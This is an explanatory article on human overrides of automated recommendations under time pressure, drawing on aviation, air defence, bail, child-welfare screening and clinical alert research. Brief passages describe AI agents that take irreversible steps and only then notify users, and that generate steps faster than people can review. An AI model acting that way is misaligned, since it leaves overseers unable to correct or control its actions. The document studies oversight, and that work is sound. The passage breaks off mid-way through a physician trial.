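# How Often Operators Override Automated Recommendations Under Time Pressure, and What This Shows About Human Oversight

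## What it means to override an automated recommendation

Automated systems classify aircraft on radar screens, warn doctors about the drugs they prescribe, tell pilots to climb or descend, and carry out office work once done by hand. In most of these settings, designers let a person refuse what the machine proposes. Safety arguments rely heavily on this power, because designers can admit that the machine will sometimes be wrong and say that a person will catch the error. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also relies on it, requiring that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into practical questions for hiring software, including when an override would be appropriate and how the design lets a person reverse an output in time.

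People use the power to override automated recommendations very unevenly. Doctors click past most of the warnings that their prescribing software shows them, while in 2003 the crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system did not stop it from shooting down two friendly aircraft. We can't yet conclude from this that either group was vigilant or careless, because the word "override" covers acts that have little in common.

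### Overrides and tempo

An override is a person's decision not to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to stop an action the system would otherwise take. Because an override requires a decision, an operator who never saw a message has not overridden it, even if the log records an override.

An operator can override a recommendation fully or partly, or put off the decision. Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list the options open to someone with diabetes whose device calculates insulin doses. The user can accept the recommended dose, give a manual dose instead, adjust the device's temporary targets, prick a finger to check their blood sugar, or switch the automation off. Giving a manual dose and switching the automation off are clearly overrides, and adjusting the targets is a partial one. Pricking a finger is neither acceptance nor refusal,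 since the user is putting off the decision to get evidence from outside the device. A record that allows only "accepted" or "rejected" misses these distinctions. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) presents a design for clinical AI that learns from clinicians' refusals. The design links every rejected recommendation to what the clinician did next for the same patient, because the refusal alone doesn't show what the clinician wanted instead.

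A setting has a high tempo when people have only seconds or minutes for each decision. Fast events are the obvious cause. The Patriot crews had about fifteen seconds to veto an engagement, according to a review of research on people who supervise several drones at once (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*).

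A high volume of recommendations also leaves operators short of time, even when no case is urgent. A clerk who must clear 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, without a break. *Learning from Disagreement* considers chronic-care platforms where clinicians face dozens of recommendations an hour, and where ten extra seconds of form-filling on each would be intolerable. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps with little human direction, add to this pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must follow intermediate steps that the agent generates faster than anyone can meaningfully review. Users keep granting the agent's repeated requests for permission and eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

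What people can do about time pressure depends on its cause. Defenders cannot slow an incoming missile, but a manager can hire a second clerk or send the first one fewer cases. When the pressure comes from the volume of work, somebody has usually chosen the pace. Both kinds of pressure may still affect performance in similar ways. In experiments with simulated combat drones that Cummings and colleagues review, operators with a light workload did well whatever decision support they had, and their performance fell when the workload was heavy. How well people supervise a system when the workload is light may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will supervise it under pressure.

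### Data, recommendations and actions

What an operator can refuse depends on which part of a task is automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A coarser division into data, recommendations and actions is enough for studying overrides.

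On an air-defence console, the altitude and speed of an aircraft are data. The label "hostile" beside its symbol is a classification, and a message proposing to engage it is a recommendation. A launch countdown that has started is an action.

Strictly speaking, an operator can override a recommendation but not data. An operator may doubt an altitude reading or misread a correct one, but the machine has not recommended anything, so if the operator then makes a terrible decision, a bad recommendation did not cause it. Accident investigators must distinguish this from cases where the machine gave a wrong recommendation and the operator followed it, because the remedy for one may not help with the other.

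A classification often works as a recommendation, even though it looks like data. If the rules of engagement permit firing on anything the system labels a ballistic missile, the label largely determines the decision before the operator acts. To reject the label, the operator has to believe the object is something else, based on evidence other than the label.

To override an automated action already under way, a person needs a working control and time to use it, and designers do not always provide both. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of automation in air traffic control, gives the example of the Airbus A320, whose software keeps the aircraft within set limits of flight. Pilots can override that protection only by turning off certain flight control computers, whereas on the Boeing 777 and the MD-11 the crew can push through the corresponding limits. AI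 agents raise a new form of the problem because they may take a step that nobody can undo and only then ask about it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls such an exchange "notification rather than control". It also points out that a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step. Even a person with a real chance to refuse can therefore refuse only what they can see at the time.

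### Consent, exception and the default

Engineers often describe the division of labour between people and machines with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan helped devise. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. Levels 5 and 6 matter most here. At level 5, in the version that the National Research Council reproduces, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

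At Level 5, approval by consent, the machine acts only if a person authorises it. Many writers call this having a human "in the loop". At Level 6, control by exception, or a human "on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these two levels differ in kind, although the step between them looks no bigger than any other on the scale. When approval is required, no output can take effect without the person's contribution, whereas a veto lets the person redirect a process that can run without them.

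The two arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing: the machine's proposal lapses under approval by consent and goes through under control by exception. Patriot can work either way. In *Patriot Wars*, the US Army psychologist Hawley (2017) explains that it will not fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises the engagement, and that in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. One machine can also mix the two. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for the driver to intervene. Calling that driver "in the loop" or "on the loop" would be meaningless without saying which decision is meant.

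Pilots tend to consider control by consent safer than control by exception. In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent and most often gave control as their reason. Their preference moved towards control by exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical. This is understandable, since having to approve every action adds work when a pilot is already short of time.

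Requiring a person's approval also doesn't guarantee that they understand what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. In each descent, either an instruction had incompatible goals or the cockpit automation implemented it wrongly. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often didn't because they failed to notice the problem, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a faulty implementation when the automation did more than they expected. Baum and Laux add that a person who clicks "approve" on everything provides no oversight, even though their approval is necessary for the outcome.

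Direct comparisons of the two arrangements do not settle which is better. Cummings and colleagues describe experiments with up to four simulated drones in which control by consent gave better performance, awareness of the situation and trust than control by exception. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, also had each participant supervise four drones, but their results were mixed. Control by exception did best on several measures, including the time that drones spent waiting for attention, but drones under it mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often. Only twelve people took part, three at each of four levels of automation, so the finding is suggestive at most. It fits the view of Cummings and colleagues that control by exception suits a task such as shutting down a reactor close to a critical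 state but is dangerous in military command, where the situation is far less certain. Under control by exception, the system acts if the operator hesitates, and an unnecessary missile launch kills people, while an unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive.

### One button in two designs

The default can determine whether an operator's action counts as agreement or refusal. Suppose a waterworks runs software that monitors the supply for contamination. When the readings look bad, the software proposes closing the main valve, a light comes on, and the operator has twenty seconds to press the only button on the console. Under approval by consent, the valve closes only if the operator presses the button, so pressing it signals agreement. Under control by exception, the valve closes unless the operator presses the button, so the same press signals refusal.

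Suppose the light comes on ten times in a night, and the busy operator looks into only four cases, judging the proposal right in two and wrong in two. Under consent, the operator presses the button for the two proposals judged right, so the valve closes twice and the other eight proposals are not carried out. Under exception, the operator presses it for the two judged wrong, so the valve closes eight times. A manager who compared the logs would find that 80 per cent of the software's proposals failed under consent and 20 per cent under exception, although the operator paid the same attention and made the same judgements on both nights. The difference comes from the six proposals nobody looked at, which lapsed under consent and took effect under exception. By the definition given above, there were two overrides each night.

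In real settings, a plan is often also already under way, and continuing it is easier than stopping it. A doctor who sees a drug warning has usually decided on a prescription and is halfway through ordering it. Some warnings hold the order until the doctor responds, so the strict default may be that nothing happens, but dismissing the warning is still easier than going back, thinking again and perhaps choosing another drug. An operator who faces an automatic launch is in the reverse position, because the launch will go ahead unless the operator stops it. To do that, the operator must decide within seconds that the launch is wrong, act on that judgment, and answer for the consequences if the threat turns out to be real.

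The doctors' high override rate and the launch crews' low one may therefore both have arisen because people continued with what was already happening. The rates alone cannot distinguish this from the possibility that most of the warnings were irrelevant and most of the launches were justified, in which case both groups judged well.

### How often, and whether rightly

We can ask how often people override automated systems when time is short, and whether they reject the systems' errors while accepting their sound advice. Evidence on one question does not answer the other.

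People can override automated recommendations too rarely or too often. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish automation bias, in which people give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, from algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even when it is right. Overriding a recommendation also does not always improve the decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that judges across the United States regularly depart from algorithmic advice and typically make matters worse by doing so. But he also cites an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible child neglect and abuse in a Pennsylvania county, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

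Researchers can count overrides with little more than a log, as long as they account for what the system does by default when the operator does not act. To judge whether an override was right, someone must also establish afterwards what the correct decision was, which can be very hard after a missile engagement or a night on a hospital ward.

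## What an override rate can and cannot show

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and a person either follows it or rejects it. A log that records only acceptances and rejections therefore merges four outcomes into two. Let *e* stand for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* for the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that people reject) and *f* for the false override rate (the share of right recommendations that people reject). The four outcomes then make up these shares of all recommendations:

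| | Person follows | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct decision: (1 − e)·(1 − f) | False override: (1 − e)·f |
| Recommendation is wrong | Missed error: e·(1 − h) | Caught error: e·h |

Adding up the right-hand column gives the override rate, R:

R = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Missed errors and false overrides together give E, the share of cases that still end in an error after the person has decided:

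E = e·(1 − h) + (1 − e)·f

The formula for E assumes a yes-or-no choice, in which rejecting a wrong recommendation leaves only the right option. A doctor who rejects one bad dose may still choose another bad dose, so the true value of E can be higher.

The override rate rises when operators correct a wrong recommendation and also when they reject a right one. The first lowers the rate of errors in final decisions, while the second raises it. A higher override rate can therefore accompany either fewer errors or more.

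### Equal rates, unequal reviewers

Suppose a program makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 (2 per cent) are wrong. Anna and Ben separately review all of them. Anna rejects 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 0.2 per cent of the right ones. Ben rejects 2 per cent of each kind, as he would if he picked cases at random.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 180 | 4 |
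| Right recommendations rejected | about 20 | 196 |
| All overrides | about 200 | 200 |
| Errors remaining | about 40 | 392 |

Anna and Ben both override about 2 per cent of recommendations, so a manager who had only the totals could not tell them apart. If nobody had reviewed the batch, 200 errors would have gone through. Anna removes four-fifths of them. Ben catches only four and turns 196 right recommendations into wrong decisions, which almost doubles the number of errors.

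A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if caught errors outnumber false overrides, so more than half of the overrides must be right. When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the amount of harm matters as well as the number of errors. Ben's work might be worthwhile if every missed error killed someone and every false override caused a minute's delay.

If the machine's error rate is known, the override rate limits how many errors reviewers could have caught and how many correct recommendations they must have rejected. Reviewers catch an error only by overriding it, so if 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong and they reject 0.5 per cent, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. If they reject 10 per cent, at least 8 per cent of all recommendations were correct but rejected. These limits are least useful when the override rate equals the machine's error rate, as it does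 for Anna and Ben, because the catch rate could then be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent. A match between the two rates therefore doesn't show that reviewers are catching the errors.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose a system issues 1,000 warnings, of which only 100 are valid, so that *e* is 90 per cent. A perfect reviewer rejects the 900 irrelevant warnings and heeds the other 100, which gives an override rate of 90 per cent. A reviewer who rejects nine warnings in ten without reading them has the same override rate but makes 180 errors, ignoring 90 valid warnings and acting on 90 irrelevant ones.

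The catch rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer either. Someone who rejects all 1,000 warnings catches every wrong one but also ignores every valid one, so we need both *h* and *f*.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people pick out signals from noise. It uses the override rates for wrong and for right recommendations to separate a person's ability to tell the two apart, called sensitivity, from their readiness to reject any recommendation, which depends on a threshold.

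In the simplest version, each recommendation leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong it looks. Some right recommendations look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with the curve for wrong recommendations centred further along the scale. The reviewer rejects whatever looks worse than the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

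d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a proportion p of cases lies. For Anna, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.002) is −2.88, so d′ is about 4.16. Ben's two rates are equal, so his d′ is zero. Moving his threshold would change how many recommendations he rejects without making his choices any better.

Anna is better than most real reviewers could be. A related measure, the area under the curve (AUC), summarises how well someone or something separates two groups whatever the threshold, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that predict whether defendants will offend or miss court before trial. On the bell-curve model, those AUCs correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and Anna's d′ corresponds to an AUC of 0.998.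 Spotting a mistyped dose is easier than predicting a crime, so human reviewers may well do better than these tools on some tasks.

A third reviewer, Clara, has a d′ of 1 and overrides 2 per cent of the same batch. She catches about 13 per cent of the errors and rejects about six right recommendations for each error she catches. If she lowered her threshold enough to catch 90 per cent of the errors, as Anna does, she would also reject 61 per cent of the right recommendations. When errors are rare, even a reviewer with some skill can reject so many right recommendations that she does more harm than good.

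The right threshold depends on which error is worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this trade-off for judges. Stricter judges jail more people who would not have offended, but release fewer who go on to offend. If strict and lenient judges differed only in their thresholds, the extra people strict judges jail would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges release. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss an analysis of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which found that the extra defendants came from the whole range of predicted risk.

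If supervisors who think their staff override too rarely urge them to reject more recommendations, the staff will lower their threshold for overriding and reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones. To raise sensitivity, which is the ability to tell good recommendations from bad, supervisors have to give staff something that helps them judge, such as time or independent evidence, and both are scarce in fast-paced work.

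### Why records seldom reveal the catch rate

The catch rate depends on how many wrong recommendations people followed as well as how many they rejected, and often nobody can tell which recommendations were wrong. A judge who jails a defendant against an algorithm's advice never finds out whether that person would have offended if released. Researchers call this the selective label problem because they can observe the outcome only for defendants whom judges release. Even for those defendants, arrest records omit unreported crimes. Judges may also have aims other than preventing crime, such as just punishment, so a decision that goes against a sound prediction is not necessarily a mistake.

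When courts assign cases to judges at random, researchers can partly make up for the missing outcomes, because lenient judges release some of the people whom strict ones would have jailed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, uses quasi-experimental methods to estimate that 90 per cent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random, which makes those judges similar to Ben. A minority did better than the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges against an adult, while the others tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of misconduct. This explanation is tentative because the sample included only 62 judges.

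In a field experiment of 1,891 cases that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, judges who received a risk tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool. Neither the advice nor the freedom to reject it measurably reduced errors here, even though an override rate of 30 per cent might suggest healthy independence.

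Accidents are a poor source for a different reason. Suppose that only missed errors cause accidents. Anna misses 20 errors and Ben misses 196, but whichever of them was on duty, investigators of any resulting accident would find that a person had failed to override the machine. The 180 errors Anna caught would lead to no accident or inquiry, and would appear only as log entries that look the same as her 20 false overrides. A collection of accidents in which operators followed a faulty machine can therefore show how such failures happen, but not how often operators prevent them.

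The people who make the decisions may lack this information too. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe hotline staff who use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. Staff did not learn how their cases turned out, whether or not they had sent an investigator. The rare exceptions came after a child had died or nearly died, when staff might hear that they had wrongly dismissed a report. They have little chance to improve when they hear only about their worst misses and never about their successes.

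Hospitals can ask experts to check a sample of overrides and judge whether each was appropriate, but few published reviews report the result. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts for doctors. The override rate was among the most common measures, but only three of the reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. The underlying studies either had clinicians judge appropriateness against earlier research and guidelines or did not report their method. In one study that Ray and colleagues cite, drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides of any type of alert, though not the highest override rate.

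Hindsight can bias such judgements. A reviewer who knows that the patient came to harm may find the warning clearer than it looked at the time, and experiments have found this bias even in professional judges. An audit confined to overrides also does not measure the catch rate. If an operator rejects only the ten most obvious errors out of 200, auditors will find every override appropriate, although the operator missed 95 per cent of the errors. To estimate *h*, auditors must also check recommendations that operators accepted or, as some organisations do, plant known errors and count how many of them operators catch.

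### A software fault in Allegheny County

A fault in the Allegheny hotline's software gave researchers a rare chance to see how people treat faulty recommendations. The county introduced the screening tool, a statistical model, in August 2016. It predicted how likely each child was to be reported again and how likely to be placed in care away from home, converted both predictions to a scale from 1 to 20, and displayed the family's highest score. If any child scored 18 or more for removal from home, the screen displayed a "mandatory" flag. Investigation was then the default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

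The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, which made many displayed scores too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, compared the scores that staff saw with scores recalculated from correct data. It covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

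Staff investigated 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory flag and overrode the other 34 per cent. Among cases that had the flag only because of the fault, they investigated 57 per cent and overrode 43 per cent. If flags are judged only by whether they matched the correct score, 43 per cent is the catch rate. The false override rate must have been close to 34 per cent, since few of the flags were wrong. These figures give a d′ of about 0.25, far nearer to Ben's than to Anna's.

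That estimate should be read with caution, because "wrong" here means only that the displayed flag differed from the recalculated one. A child with a correctly calculated high score may have been safe, so some of the apparent false overrides were probably good decisions. There were also few wrong flags. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers' 2022 reanalysis of the data, counted only 41 in its sample, so chance could easily produce a gap of nine percentage points.

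The evidence is much stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The outcomes supported their choices. More than half of the underscored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others. In the 2022 sample, nearly 2,000 cases lacked a mandatory flag they should have carried. Staff investigated them about as often as cases that had the flag. However, most of the cases missing the flag still had fairly high displayed scores, so staff seldom saw a score suggesting that the family was safe.

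The reanalysis also complicates the finding about wrong flags. It compared wrongly flagged cases with unflagged ones of similar true risk, and found signs that the flag made staff more likely to investigate and that these extra investigations less often led to services. The sample was too small to be conclusive. Both papers can be right, since staff may have rejected wrong flags slightly more often than correct ones while still following many of them. On this evidence, people were better at noticing danger the tool had missed than at rejecting a false alarm, which required a supervisor's signature.

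The fault affected the model's inputs, but staff noticed the problem because they could still read the correct family history in the county's records and knew what the caller had said. Many had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. Unlike an air-defence crew with fifteen seconds and a single screen, they had an independent way to reach the answer and enough time to use it.

Another possible explanation is that staff made up their minds from the call and the records and paid little attention to the score. They would then have departed from faulty scores more often than from sound ones without detecting the errors. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, observed something like this in Douglas County, Colorado. They analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports. In some of these meetings,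 the team could see a risk score after its first discussion. Team members accepted the score without question when it agreed with them and explained it away when it didn't, saying for instance that it gave too much weight to a family's past. They dismissed one report that scored 19 out of 20 because they said the score missed the nuances of the case. A high score changed a decision only twice.

Allegheny's staff cannot have ignored their tool completely. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have received a mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of such cases. Still, the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the protection came from people forming their own view first, it could fade as staff join who have never worked without a score, even if the override rate stayed the same.

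### Later trials of risk scores

The Allegheny data are now about a decade old and concern a simple statistical model. Later researchers have mostly stopped classifying individual overrides as right or wrong, and have instead compared what happens to children when staff have a score and when they do not. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 reports in which teams had minutes to decide on each family. Where teams could consult a score, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21 per cent, with no rise in the total number of investigations. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool let them concentrate on information it lacked, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

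A trial with 4,752 reports in Northampton County also found a benefit. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports that giving supervisors a score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. In Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that staff dismissed fewer high-risk cases in which a child later had to leave home after the tool was introduced. Investigations of high-risk families that did not end in a removal also became more common, as one would expect if the mandatory flag lowered the threshold for investigating. Two of the three authors helped build the tool, and the study compared periods before and after its introduction, so the two randomised trials are stronger evidence.

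These results usefully balance the bail research, where overrides mostly made decisions worse. But a trial measures only the value of the score if it compares people who have a score with people who do not. To measure the value of the human veto, researchers would need a third group of cases that the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills could not include one for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated its results from their data. They concluded that staff with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone.

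## Automation bias and how experiments measure it

Records from hotlines and courts seldom show which recommendations were wrong. In experiments, researchers know because they plan the errors. They give people an automated aid, make it fail at chosen moments, and count how often people still follow it.

Psychologists usually discuss the results as automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a computer reports a fire, although the gauges read normal. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared. Only commission errors are failures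 to override, because an omission error involves no recommendation to reject. Researchers study the two together because in both cases the person may have relied on the machine's output instead of checking the evidence.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Automation bias concerns how much weight people give a machine's output when they make a decision. It is easy to confuse with complacency, which is reduced monitoring. An operator who stops checking the gauges because the computer has been right for months is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. Complacency can lead to automation bias, because an operator who isn't watching the gauges won't see a reading that contradicts the computer. Researchers who record only the operator's final choice cannot tell which of the two was responsible.

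Nor does every mistaken acceptance show a bias. A machine that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally mislead someone who had every reason to follow it. Whether following was reasonable depends on how likely the machine was to be wrong and on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is wrong, given everything the person knows at that moment. Let *F* be the loss from following a wrong recommendation and *J* the loss from rejecting a right one. The person should override when

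p·F > (1 − p)·J

which is the same as

p > J / (F + J)

If following a wrong recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a right one, the person should override only when the machine is more likely wrong than right. If it does nine times as much harm, the person should override whenever the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds 10 per cent, which means rejecting many recommendations that are probably correct.

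The value of *p* changes as evidence comes in. Suppose a gauge that is right 99 per cent of the time contradicts an alarm that is right 94 per cent of the time. If the two fail independently, the chance that only the alarm is right is 0.94 × 0.01, or 0.0094, and the chance that only the gauge is right is 0.06 × 0.99, or 0.0594. Because they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the probability that the alarm is wrong is 0.0594 / (0.0094 + 0.0594), about 86 per cent. An operator who has read the gauge should override the alarm, unless rejecting a true alarm would be far worse than following a false one. For an operator who has not read the gauge, *p* is still 6 per cent, so following the alarm looks sensible.

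That operator might be at fault for not checking, but checking takes time and effort. With equal losses, someone who follows the alarm without checking expects to lose 6 per cent of *F* each time. Even a perfect check is worth making only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that. A pilot who can avoid a crash with a glance should glance, but a clerk with hundreds of forms and only trivial errors to catch may reasonably check only a few. When work comes quickly, each check takes time from another decision, so checking somewhat less can be a sound response to a heavy load.

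Experimenters cannot establish automation bias from error counts alone. They also need to know how reliable the aid was, what other evidence people had, and how much time and effort it would have taken to use that evidence.

### The first laboratory experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that met most of these conditions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives a full account of it. Eighty students operated a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention, while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. They had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal.

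Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid would sometimes fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, or 41 per cent. Students without an aid failed to respond to an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but 2.44 misses out of six is an accuracy of 59 per cent. The comparison is persuasive because both groups saw the same gauges and neither received a prompt. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, or 65 per cent. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

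The gauges were never wrong, so by the rule above, a student who compared a wrong directive with them had no reason to follow it. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. They estimated that its directives were right 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. Those who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer errors. Doubting the aid may have helped them avoid errors, or catching more of its failures may have led them to rate it as less reliable.

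The aid was still useful. Skitka's averages allow a breakdown of the 100 events, in which "correct" on the events the aid missed means that the student responded at all:

| | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

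With the aid, students gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six. If they had kept behaving the same way, the net gain would have vanished once the aid failed on roughly a fifth of events instead of 12 per cent. The same behaviour can therefore look helpful or dangerously biased, depending on how often the experimenter makes the aid fail.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. In an experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, and pairs did no better than students working alone. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Explaining automation bias to students beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

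*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used a task closer to military command, in which eighteen participants had to decide quickly which friendly unit should fire on which enemy target. Some aids only organised the information, while others recommended a choice. All the aids made mistakes, some more often than others. Among the more reliable aids, a mistake reduced accuracy more when the aid recommended a decision than when it only organised information. Among the less reliable ones, mistakes by both types of aid reduced accuracy. One plausible explanation is that people who receive organised information still have to compare the options and may notice something odd while doing so, whereas a recommendation lets them skip the comparison.

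Cummings saw signs of the same problem in tests of a simple decision aid for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a missile that controllers can redirect in flight. Giving controllers more automation did not necessarily improve their performance.

### Whether people look at the contrary evidence

Someone who follows a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the machine anyway. Asking people afterwards does not reliably show which happened. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation gave them chances to make both kinds of error. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there, so a pilot may sincerely report having confirmed a warning without having done so.

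Skitka showed seventy students the conflicting evidence directly. They imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that the second engine was failing. Mosier, Palmer and Degani had used a similar puzzle in a flight simulator. The students made 18 choices, each time knowing how often the computer and the gauges were right and whether the nearest airport was close or far.

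Skitka scored each choice +1 for siding with the computer and −1 for siding with the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no preference for the computer overall, although one group leaned towards it and another towards the gauges. They mostly went with whichever source was more reliable, wherever the airport was. The rule requires this because shutting down the wrong engine is equally bad whichever source caused the mistake, so only the probabilities matter. In a second version, 69 students had to decide whether to stop an overheating car, and the average was −0.01.

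Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator followed wrong directives because they failed to check them, not because they saw the gauges and discounted them. Skitka inferred this from a different task, in which people read written scenarios that included what each source indicated and how far to trust it, and had no joystick to manage. The scenarios show that people can weigh a machine's advice sensibly when someone else has gathered the evidence. The conclusion is still useful for fast-paced work, because it suggests that operators may lack the time to look more than the judgement to use what they see.

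### Doctors given wrong advice

The conclusion fits medicine less well, because a doctor can study the evidence carefully and still misread it. Unlike a gauge, a mammogram has to be interpreted, and an automated suggestion may affect how the doctor reads it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

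| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored within three percentage points of one another when the suggestions were correct. Wrong suggestions revealed a large difference in their ability to work independently, although even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of those images right. A hospital that monitored its radiologists only while the software was working well could easily miss this difference.

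These figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because they include no scores for radiologists working without suggestions. Suppose inexperienced readers would have rated 60 per cent of the images correctly on their own. Right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40, so the 60-point fall in the table would combine both effects. Skitka's simulator study avoided this problem by including a group with no aid.

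*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan carried out in 2025. The 44 physicians who took part had all completed 20 hours of training in using large language models and evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about twelve minutes a case. They could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

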